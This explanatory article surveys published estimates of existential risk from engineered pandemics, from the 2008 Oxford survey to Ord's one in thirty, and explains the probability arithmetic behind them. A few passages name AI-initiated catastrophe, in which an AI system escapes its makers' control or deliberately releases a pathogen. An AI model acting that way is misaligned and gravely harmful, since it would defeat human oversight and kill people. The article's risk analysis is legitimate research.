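# Published probabilities of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and AI's share of them

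## What these probabilities measure

An engineered pandemic starts with a pathogen that people or machines have made or modified, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. No such pandemic has come close to ending humanity, but since 2008 a few researchers, institutes and forecasting panels have published probabilities that one will do so or will permanently ruin humanity's future. These range from about two in a million per century to one in thirty, which is more than fifteen thousand times higher. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the highest figure in 2020.

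AI enters these estimates in two ways. Some researchers try to estimate how much AI systems add to biological risk by helping people with the science, usually for disasters far smaller than extinction. Others publish a probability of catastrophe from AI as a whole, including the ways they think it might kill people with a pathogen. The US Congress also passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, which the policy research organisation RAND (2024) carried out.

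When two published numbers differ, the people behind them may disagree about the world. Quite often they have simply answered different questions.

### Outcomes, from epidemic to extinction

The gravest outcome in this literature is existential catastrophe, which Ord (2020) defines in *The precipice* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides it into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Under this definition, a pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Philosophers still disagree about the definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares accounts based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential.

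RAND defines existential risk more narrowly, as the risk of human extinction only. In AI circles, the usual term is p(doom), a best guess at the probability that AI causes some kind of doomsday. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

Forecasters need a population cut-off to define extinction. In 2022, 169 people forecast long-run dangers to humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose organisers counted a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction. That threshold is very hard to reach. A RAND researcher pointed out in Scientific American in 2025 that a pathogen lethal to 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

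Global catastrophe is less severe than extinction and has no single threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another of the death of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. The XPT's organisers chose 10% and added that the deaths must fall within five years. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history clearly meets that standard, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades.

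Much of the recent work on AI and biology uses a far lower death threshold. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. A catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's roughly eight billion people would cause about 800 million deaths, 8,000 times that threshold.

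Someone's probability for one of these outcomes is a surprisingly poor guide to their probability for another. The XPT offers a direct check because its organisers asked the same two groups about several thresholds. The groups were biorisk experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments on short-term geopolitical questions. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median answers for engineered pathogens.

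| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 10% dies within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' and experts' probabilities differ by less than a factor of four for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but by a factor of a hundred for extinction. Between those two rows, the superforecasters' probability drops 80-fold and the experts' only threefold, so no fixed ratio converts a probability of catastrophe into a probability of extinction. The expert column is shaky because only seven biorisk experts answered the survey behind the lower two rows. Conversion is difficult partly because the step from mass death to extinction depends on things that matter much less to mass death itself, such as whether a disease would reach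 communities that had cut themselves off, and whether the last survivors could feed themselves and have children.

### Horizons, and turning annual risk into century risk

A probability also depends on the period it covers. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked about 2028 alone, RAND's assessment covers the next 30 years, the XPT's longest forecasts run to 2100, and Ord's estimates cover a hundred years. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, warns that Ord's numbers are not directly comparable with the XPT's because his cover a different period and a broader outcome.

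Arithmetic can remove some of the mismatch. Suppose the chance of a disaster is p in any one year and stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. What remains is the chance of at least one disaster in that time:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of P over n years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* applies this formula to the XPT, with n = 78 for the years from 2023 to 2100.

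A probability of one in thirty over 100 years is equivalent to a constant annual probability of 1 − (29/30)^(1/100), which is about 0.034%, or roughly one in 2,950. Dividing by 100 gives 0.033%, which is close enough for risks this small.

Multiplying an annual probability by the number of years causes larger errors when the probability is larger. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in the 2028 study put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year. Over 75 years that becomes 1 − 0.997^75, or about 20%. Multiplying 0.3% by 75 gives 0.225, which is the expected number of such epidemics and slightly higher than the probability of at least one. At 1.5% a year, multiplication gives an impossible probability of 112.5%, while the formula gives 68%.

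The 20% concerns 100,000 deaths, a far smaller catastrophe than the existential one to which Ord gives a one in thirty chance. Several XPT teams arrived at a similar number for a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, which at today's population means at least 80 million deaths. They took the historical rate of such events to be 0.3 to 0.35% a year and, as Williams reports, extrapolated it to about 20 to 24% by 2100.

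All these conversions assume a constant annual risk. That is reasonable for asteroids and supervolcanoes, and RAND expects those risks to hold steady. However, it finds that global catastrophic risk overall is rising and is likely to rise further over the coming decade. The assumption is hard to defend for engineered pathogens, because the risk depends on what people can make and how well they can respond. Most XPT teams thought technology would let more people produce dangerous pathogens. Forecasters also pointed to better vaccines and surveillance, so it is debatable whether the net effect will be to raise or lower the risk.

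Forecasts for several dates allow a rough test of whether forecasters expect a constant annual risk. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for human extinction caused by AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Spread evenly within each period, that is about 0.00001% a year up to 2030, 0.0015% a year for the next two decades and 0.007% a year after 2050, a rise of several hundredfold. The AI experts' figures of 0.02%, 1.1% and 3% imply an annual risk that climbs about twentyfold after 2030 and then falls somewhat after mid-century. These forecasts are about AI, and there is no equivalent series for pathogens, but they show how badly a constant rate can fit what forecasters believe. An annual figure calculated from a century figure is an average and may be far off for next year.

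### Conditional estimates

Most of the headline numbers are unconditional, meaning the forecaster has already allowed for everything that might happen along the way, including laws that governments might pass. A conditional estimate assumes that a stated event happens first, and it can be much higher.

After the XPT, its organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, against 0.225% for extinction from AI without the assumption. For the AI experts it was 6% against 2%. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, but the general relation between such figures is simple:

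P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI)

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2070 a 20% chance, and puts the probability of extinction at 1% if it arrives and 0.03% if it doesn't. (The 20% and the 0.03% are invented for this example.) Their overall probability of extinction is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.03%, or 0.224%, so quoting the 1% without its condition would overstate their view more than fourfold. Once AGI has arrived, the 1% is the better guide, and quoting the outdated 0.224% would understate their view.

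### AI-enabled and AI-initiated catastrophes

An AI-enabled biological catastrophe is one that people cause with help from AI. In an AI-initiated one, an AI system outside human control causes the catastrophe. "AI-attributable" covers both. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe: people use it to attack one another, it advances sciences such as biology faster than anyone can govern them, or its makers lose control of it. The first two routes are AI-enabled, and the third is AI-initiated.

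Where forecasters draw the line between AI risk and biological risk can affect the numbers. The XPT's biorisk experts gave much higher odds of extinction from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar odds for laboratory escapes and the use of bioweapons. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen, which the bioweapons questions would miss because they covered only states and human individuals or organisations. A forecaster could classify such an event as an AI risk or a biological one, and adding the two totals would then count it twice.

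### Degrees of belief, and how people reach them

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, distinguish two meanings of probability. A frequentist probability is based on how often something has happened in the past. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief, which a person should justify to others and revise as evidence comes in. Only the Bayesian meaning is of much use for human extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot supply a rate. No historical record could include human extinction anyway, because nobody would be left to write it.

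When Ord gives one in thirty, he means that he is about as confident of the catastrophe as he would be of drawing one particular ticket from a box of thirty. ÓhÉigeartaigh stresses that Ord offers his figures only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. On that reading, an estimate of 3% hardly differs from one of 2% but seriously conflicts with one of 0.01%. Because there is so little evidence to correct it, a person's starting belief also affects their estimate unusually strongly. Five of 157 XPT participants put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and under the Bayesian rule for revising beliefs, no evidence could change that estimate.

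People reach these numbers in three ways, which they sometimes mix.

The quickest method is personal judgment, in which one person weighs the evidence and names a figure, as Ord did. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a database of existential risk estimates, cautions that many of these estimates are little more than quick guesses, typically from people who already worry about the subject more than most.

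Surveys and forecasting panels pool many people's judgments, usually by taking the median, in the hope that individual errors cancel out. That works poorly when participants share a bias, and the XPT's organisers recruited some experts through groups that study existential risk. Discussion may not resolve disagreements either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of debate did not materially change the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters.

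Calculation from data starts with recorded events, such as smaller outbreaks or laboratory accidents, and estimates the probability of a larger disaster by extrapolating from them or by multiplying the probabilities of each step towards it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines this approach with expert opinion to estimate how much AI adds to the danger from lone attackers. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the inputs require judgment and can affect the result more than anything else. Beard and colleagues cite two calculations of the chance that influenza research would start a global pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

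## Three estimates from before 2020

Before Ord, a 2008 conference survey, a 2015 foundation report and a 2017 journal article had estimated the risk. Their figures for extinction or permanent collapse caused by an engineered pathogen range from 2% a century down to about two in a million. The 2017 article takes its highest figure from the 2008 survey, so the estimates are not all independent.

### The Oxford conference survey of 2008

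In July 2008 people interested in global catastrophes met in Oxford for a four-day conference, where participants answered an informal questionnaire about the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, including these:

| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
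|---|---|---|---|
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but one-fortieth as likely to end humanity. They gave a 5% probability that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill a billion people, and the same probability that it would cause human extinction.

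The 2% is hard to weigh because Sandberg and Bostrom don't report how many people answered, what share of participants that was or how many worked in biology. Bostrom (2013) later described the respondents as mainly academic experts on different catastrophic risks, and warned that their views might not represent those of experts more widely. These respondents, too, were probably more worried about the subject than most.

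Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a row blank because they meant zero. If a quarter of the participants had done so, the true median would be only the 33rd percentile of the remaining answers. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total probability when someone lists the possibilities separately, and the availability heuristic, which makes vivid dangers seem more likely.

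The engineered-pandemic figure is about a tenth of the 19% for extinction from any cause, but the rows overlap, so they don't divide that total neatly. Nuclear wars are also wars, and a pandemic that an army started could belong in two rows. Even without overlap, medians need not add up to the total.

### The Global Challenges Foundation's report of 2015

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) collected probabilities for the Global Challenges Foundation, which wanted governments and businesses to take extreme risks seriously. It uses the usual formula for risk, probability multiplied by impact, and calls an impact infinite if all human life ends or if civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. Infinite impact is close to what Ord later called existential catastrophe.

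They also define an "infinite threshold", which a disaster crosses if it is large enough to set off a chain of events that could end in the collapse of civilisation and, later, in an infinite impact. For pandemics, they have in mind a disease that kills at least two billion people. Humanity could still recover after crossing the threshold, so each risk has two probabilities, one for crossing the threshold and one for infinite impact. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a disaster past the threshold leads to an infinite impact.

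| Risk over the next 100 years | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Implied chance of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| AI | 0 to 10% | 0 to 10% | close to certain |

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological systems. Pamlin and Armstrong say that one of its most damaging results would be an engineered pathogen, which might come from warfare, terrorism or a laboratory accident. Their separate entry for global pandemics covers diseases that emerge in nature.

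The report therefore contains four numbers that a reader might take for its estimate of pandemic risk, which is why later summaries quote figures ranging from 0.0001% to 5%. Both extremes come from the global pandemic row, but they describe outcomes of very different severity. The figure to compare with Ord's is the 0.01% (one in ten thousand) for an infinite impact from synthetic biology, which is more than 300 times lower than his.

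Pamlin and Armstrong attribute the 0.01% to "available assessments", which for synthetic biology meant estimates of its possible use in war. Those estimates relied on assumptions about how a pathogen would have to differ from existing ones. Pamlin and Armstrong call their numbers placeholders and expect that some may change by orders of magnitude.

The step from threshold to permanence is especially weak. Pamlin and Armstrong explain their very low figure for natural pandemics by noting that a disease does no direct damage to infrastructure or the rest of the ecosystem, so survivors would be better placed to recover. An engineered human disease would not directly damage infrastructure either. Yet their figures imply that a synthetic biology disaster, once past the threshold, is 500 times more likely than a natural pandemic to become permanent. An engineered organism could be deadlier or could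 attack a crucial part of the ecosystem, which might explain some of the gap, but they do not derive the factor of 500 in their chapter on probabilities.

### The three models of 2017

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) asked whether spending to prevent extinction by bioweapons does more good than spending to prevent smaller attacks. To answer this, they needed at least a rough probability of extinction. They couldn't get one from history, so they tried three approaches, which they call models.

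**Model 1** is the 2008 survey. Millett and Snyder-Beattie like it because it directly measures the quantity they want, but they call the answers "likely highly subjective and unreliable". They report it as a range from 0.05% to 2% a century. The 0.05% is the survey's median for natural pandemics, so the range doesn't measure uncertainty about engineered ones.

**Model 2** starts with laboratory research on potentially pandemic pathogens. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had written a long report on the risks and benefits of such work, and put the annual chance that an accident with it in the United States starts a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie double the figure. They then assume that the United States does a quarter of the world's relevant research, and multiply by four:

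0.002% to 0.1% × 2 × 4 = 0.016% to 0.8% a year

That is the chance of a pandemic of any size. To get to an existential catastrophe, they assume that one in every 10,000 such pandemics causes one:

0.016% to 0.8% × 1/10,000 = 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year

Over a century, this comes to between 0.00016% and 0.008%. The lower figure rounds to the "two in a million" at the bottom of the published range.

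The earlier inputs are already uncertain. At 0.8% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic from laboratory research in a century would be 55%, compared with about 1.6% at the lower end. The one-in-10,000 figure has even less support. Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that it is somewhat arbitrary, though they also consider it excessively conservative, meaning too low. It has to account for scientists who intend harm as well as the possibility that civilisation collapses after a bad outbreak and never recovers. The result is directly proportional to this figure, so using one in 100 would give 0.016% to 0.8% a century, while one in a million would give a hundredth of the published estimates.

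The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks* that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their estimates. He notes that Gryphon's report never mentions existential risk and that the largest death toll it models is 80 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite a suggestion that some modified pathogens could kill up to a billion people, but even that would leave most of humanity alive. Gryphon's work therefore supports the first line of the calculation but not the second.

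**Model 3** extrapolates from past attacks and wars. It uses a power law, a pattern in which every tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor, however large the toll already is. In its simplest form:

P(an event kills at least x people) = x^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly large events become rare. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie take a value of about 0.5 from earlier research, so that an attack ten times deadlier is about three times less likely. They then assume one attack a year, and assume that a tenth of attacks that kill more than five billion people lead to extinction through the breakdown of society or other after-effects:

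(5 billion)^(−0.5) = 0.000014

0.000014 × 1 attack a year × 10% = 0.0000014, or 0.00014% a year

For war they use data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, which give an exponent of 0.41 and roughly one new war every two years. They assume that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of wars with more than five billion deaths, and again that a tenth of those catastrophes end in extinction:

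(5 billion)^(−0.41) = about 0.0001

0.0001 × 0.5 wars a year × 10% × 10% = 0.0000005, or 0.00005% a year

War and terrorism together give a probability of about 0.00019% a year, or 0.02% a century (about 1 in 5,000). Millett and Snyder-Beattie present the two results as the ends of a range, from 0.005% to 0.014% a century, but adding them makes more sense because war and terrorism are different ways for the same catastrophe to happen.

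### From small attacks to five billion deaths

Model 3 starts from data, which makes it look more objective than the others, but no biological attack in the data killed more than a handful of people.

The formula gives the chance that an attack is very large, provided that it kills at least one person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply this by one attack a year, but many of the incidents behind that rate were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Gryphon's report listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only one of them, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed anyone (five people). If one attack a year followed this power law, attacks with at least 100 deaths would happen about once a decade, or about four times in that period. Counting only the fatal attack cuts the terrorism estimate about fortyfold, from 0.014% a century to roughly 0.00035%.

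The estimate depends just as much on the exponent. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 makes an attack that kills five billion people nine times less likely, and lowering it to 0.4 makes one nine times more likely. The value of 0.5 comes from chemical and biological attacks combined, although chemical weapons can't spread from person to person. The paper's example of a very large attack is the one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which caused more than a thousand casualties, most of them injuries. By Ord's count, the cult's nerve agent attacks killed 22 people in all. Five billion deaths is more than eight orders of magnitude larger, and there are no data in between to show whether the pattern continues.

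The power law can't continue forever, because an attack can't kill more people than exist. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a world population of seven billion. With an exponent of 0.5, about 85% of the probability they assign to attacks that kill more than five billion people is for attacks that kill more than seven billion. Removing those impossible attacks would reduce the estimate to less than a sixth of its value, while treating them all as extinctions would make it more than eight times higher. Neither choice is obviously right, and the data aren't enough to decide between them.

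One remedy is to fit a truncated power law, a curve that falls faster at the extreme. In a discussion of the forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction*, one commenter found that such a curve fitted a dataset of past pandemics well, whereas an ordinary power law implied more pandemics on the scale of 1918 or COVID-19 than the record contains. The truncated curve gave much lower probabilities for the worst cases. The dataset covers disease outbreaks in general, so the result shows only that the power-law assumption can fail in a related field. Thorstad also thinks that power-law estimates of existential risk from biology face serious difficulties, and adds that even the published power-law estimate most favourable to Ord's view is orders of magnitude below one in thirty.

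The extrapolation for war rests on more events and far larger death tolls, but few of those deaths involved biological weapons. Wars grow as states mobilise armies and draw in allies, which is different from how a disease spreads. Millett and Snyder-Beattie justify their 10% share by noting that states used biological weapons in both world wars and developed them during the Cold War. Their own figures for Japan's attacks on Chinese towns, the best-documented case, average 330 casualties each, with one outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. This is weak evidence that such weapons would cause a tenth of the wars that kill most of humanity.

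The historical record may well understate the risk, though the power law can't show by how much. Rare, enormous events account for most deaths from terrorism and war. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, caused most of the terrorism deaths in the United States, so a forecaster who looked only at typical attacks would miss most of the harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also stress that their historical data leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, which is technology that lets many more people build advanced bioweapons.

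### The chance that mass death becomes permanent

The estimates in all three publications depend on the probability that a disaster that kills huge numbers of people is also one from which humanity never recovers. The 2008 survey had no direct question about this probability, but dividing its median for extinction by its median for a billion deaths gives a rough equivalent.

| Source and starting event | Chance of extinction or permanent collapse |
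|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom: engineered pandemic, at least 1 billion dead | 1 in 5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: natural pandemic, at least 1 billion dead | 1 in 100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong: synthetic biology, past the threshold | 1 in 100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong: global pandemic, past the threshold | 1 in 50,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie: any pandemic from laboratory research | 1 in 10,000 |
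| Millett and Snyder-Beattie: attack or war, more than 5 billion dead | 1 in 10 |

The starting events differ, so some spread is reasonable, but the 2017 figures are still hard to reconcile. If pandemics followed the power law for terrorism in Model 3, about 2.8% of those that killed at least four million people would kill more than five billion. A tenth of these would end in extinction, or about one in 350 of the original group. Model 2 assumes a one in 10,000 chance of extinction for pandemics whose expected death tolls also start at four million.

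The estimates differ much less for the earlier step. Participants in the 2008 survey gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic with a billion deaths, and Pamlin and Armstrong gave a 1% chance of synthetic biology crossing their threshold. That is a tenfold difference, compared with a 200-fold difference for extinction or permanent collapse. The superforecasters and biorisk experts in the XPT later showed the same pattern.

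Millett and Snyder-Beattie review what evidence there is about this step. Disease has driven several amphibian species extinct, but only one known mammal, a rat on Christmas Island. Some Native American peoples lost between 86% and 98% of their population after contact with Europeans, particularly where several diseases arrived together among people with no immunity. Even those horrifying losses fell well short of extinction. To kill everyone, a disease would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure, and evolution may select against a germ that is both extremely lethal and extremely contagious. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that deliberate design could remove some of these obstacles. None of this evidence yields a figure for this step, whether one in 10 or one in 10,000.

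### What the authors of the 2017 paper claimed

Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their estimates as initial guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that announced the paper as its researchers' work, also called them "rough initial estimates". The paper's main claim is about value for money, which requires much less precise estimates.

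They suppose that $250 billion buys the world a century of better health systems, and that this cuts the risk of extinction by 1%. The cost of saving one year of life is then:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

Here C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of extinctions in a century, L the years of life that an extinction would destroy and R the 1% reduction. They use about 10^16 for L, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years. The lowest probability in Model 2 gives a cost of about $1,600 per life-year, and the highest in Model 1 gives about 12 cents. Spending the same amount to reduce the risk of attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people costs at least $250,000 per life-year. Even if the lowest probability of extinction were a hundred times too high, reducing that risk would still cost less per life-year.

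Most of that advantage comes from counting people who don't yet exist. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 1 to 5% a year, the cost under Models 2 and 3 rises to between $110,000 and $16 million per life-year. That is worse value than ordinary health care, though they find it is still better value than spending on smaller attacks.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations like this one often ignore background risk, meaning the other dangers that might end humanity anyway. If humanity faced a constant 2% chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last about 5,000 more years, and preventing one extinction would save less than 1/300 of the years of life assumed in this calculation. One reply is that the risk may fall once humanity gets through a dangerous period. The objection affects the estimated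 value of reducing the risk but not the estimated probability.

The paper also argues that uncertainty should raise the estimate. Suppose someone is 90% confident in Model 3's 0.02% a century, and thinks the true risk is 1% if the model is wrong. (The 90% and the 1% are invented for this example.) Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.12%, six times the model's figure. This reasoning is sound, since a probability that is already tiny has far more room to rise than to fall. But most of the 0.12% comes from the invented 1%, so the estimate again depends on personal judgment. Snyder-Beattie himself later gave a much higher figure, 1 to 3%.

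### AI as a separate danger

None of these publications estimates how much AI adds to biological risk. Sandberg and Bostrom list deaths from superintelligent AI in a separate row without saying how the AI would kill, so deaths from a pathogen released by an AI could count there or under engineered pandemics.

Pamlin and Armstrong devote a chapter to how one risk can worsen another. They link AI to nanotechnology because AI could design nanoscale weapons and nanotechnology could give an AI more tools. They also link synthetic biology to nanotechnology, but not to AI, except to say that a safe AI could help against every type of risk. Elsewhere they mention the dangers of technologies that AI would make possible, without singling out biology or giving a number.

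Millett and Snyder-Beattie don't mention AI. They expect biotechnology to become cheaper and require less expertise, which is also how people now expect AI to increase the danger, but they leave that change out of their calculations. Their estimate of 0.02% a century is therefore an extrapolation from past attacks and wars, and it can't be used to estimate the risk in a future without AI.

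## Toby Ord's one in thirty

In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Ord estimates a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. That is about 170 times the 0.02% a century that Millett and Snyder-Beattie had extrapolated from past attacks and wars. The number comes from a table of Ord's personal estimates, which he discussed the week the book came out in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

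| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other dangers that people create, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
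| Unforeseen dangers that people create | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Any cause | 1 in 6 |

Engineered pandemics make up about a fifth of the total risk in Ord's estimates. He thinks they are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to ruin humanity's future, and more than 300 times as likely as natural pandemics. The rows add up to 19%, or 18% if the dangers are independent. His overall estimate of one in six is about 17%, but the numbers are too rough for the difference to matter.

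### How firmly Ord holds the number

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he used the table to separate his own subjective estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. He doesn't think a reader who follows his account of a risk must arrive at his number. He published the numbers anyway because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only in words like "serious", which could mean one in a million or something far higher. He had already noted in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018) that two people who disagree about whether a risk is "tiny" may both have 1% in mind.

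In that 2018 conversation he gave about 5% for biology, 10% for AI and the same one in six overall. He also said the biological risk was perhaps a half or a quarter of the AI risk, which would make it 2.5 to 5%. The book's 3.3% is within that range, so the apparent drop from 5% probably doesn't reflect a change of mind.

In the table's caption, Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For engineered pandemics, that gives a range from one in 90 to one in ten. Even one in 90 is more than fifty times the 2017 extrapolation. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), a forum post by a researcher who worked with Convergence Analysis, calls a range of this width surprisingly precise for such a subject. It adds that the true risk couldn't be a hundred times higher than some of Ord's estimates, though it could be orders of magnitude lower.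 This applies to one in 30, since a hundred times that would exceed 100%.

A commenter on the post suggests that the factor of 3 reflects rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2. That would explain the entries of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. It doesn't explain one in 30, which is almost exactly halfway between one in ten and one in 100 on a logarithmic scale. Ord seems to have thought that one in ten was too high and one in 100 too low.

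### A forecast that includes humanity's response

Ord's estimates already allow for how people will respond to the risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his total would be about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks. In 2018 he had put the same figure at a third to a half. He compares the century to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove in time.

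Ord doesn't divide the one in three by cause. If humanity's efforts halved every risk equally, the risk from engineered pandemics would be about one in 15 before those efforts. But he finds "business as usual" hard to define, since it could mean today's level of effort or today's rate of improvement. That is partly why his main figures are ordinary probabilities that don't assume any particular policy.

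Ord expects people to respond because he thinks that the arguments are persuasive and that near misses will make the danger impossible to ignore. His estimate of one in 30 is therefore partly a forecast about politics. Someone who agreed with him about the biology but had less faith in governments should give a higher probability.

Ord also expects the risk to vary over the century. In the interview, he says he doesn't really think the worst outcomes from AI or engineered pandemics could happen in the following year, though they could well happen within the century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, one in 30 works out to one in 2,950 a year, which on his view would be too high for the early 2020s and too low for some later decades.

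### What 2,000 centuries of survival can show

Ord starts with natural risks, which have a long record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. At a constant risk of r per century, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r)^2000.

| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |

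A natural risk of 1% a century is therefore practically impossible. The argument covers every natural danger, including undiscovered ones. Ord concludes that the risk is probably below one in 2,000. In the book's section on pandemics, which is online in an authorised Japanese translation, he also rules out anything above 0.1%, based partly on the survival of similar species. The other species matter because *Homo sapiens* alone would still have had a 14% chance of surviving a risk of 0.1% a century. The survival record barely distinguishes one in 2,000 from one in 10,000, so Ord's figure for natural pandemics is also partly a judgment.

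Wiblin raises the well-known objection that only survivors can look back at their own history, so they would find no extinction in it however dangerous the past had been. Ord replies that observers can still learn from how long their species has lasted, because if the risk were high, nearly everyone asking the question would belong to a much younger species. Koehler objects that a much younger species might not have had time to become clever enough to ask. Ord concedes that this causes complications and that some theories of how to reason about one's own existence would create problems for parts of the book.

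The argument works only if the risk has stayed constant or fallen. For asteroids and volcanoes it probably has, since people now live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops. This is less clear for pandemics, and Ord counts even natural ones as partly caused by humans. There are about a thousand times as many people as there were for most of human history. They keep large numbers of animals in unhealthy conditions near their homes, crowd into cities and, as Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking, can reach almost anywhere in about a day. Hygiene, medicine, public health agencies and an understanding of what causes disease reduce the risk.

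Ord doesn't know whether the risk has risen or fallen overall, but he thinks the size of the change matters more than its direction. He thinks a 1% risk of extinction from natural pandemics is unlikely, because it would be at least twenty times higher than the survival record allows for the past. He also notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without causing its civilisation to collapse, and that the 1918 influenza hardly slowed the world's development. Permanent collapse is harder to rule out, because the fossil record is evidence only about extinction.

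### Why engineered pathogens might be worse

The survival record can't put an upper limit on the risk from engineered pathogens, because people have been able to make them for only a few decades. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the lack of a limit removes one source of reassurance but doesn't show that the risk is high. He allows that some of that reassurance may carry over. If people survived past disasters because they are resilient, and not just because few disasters happened, that resilience should help against new dangers too.

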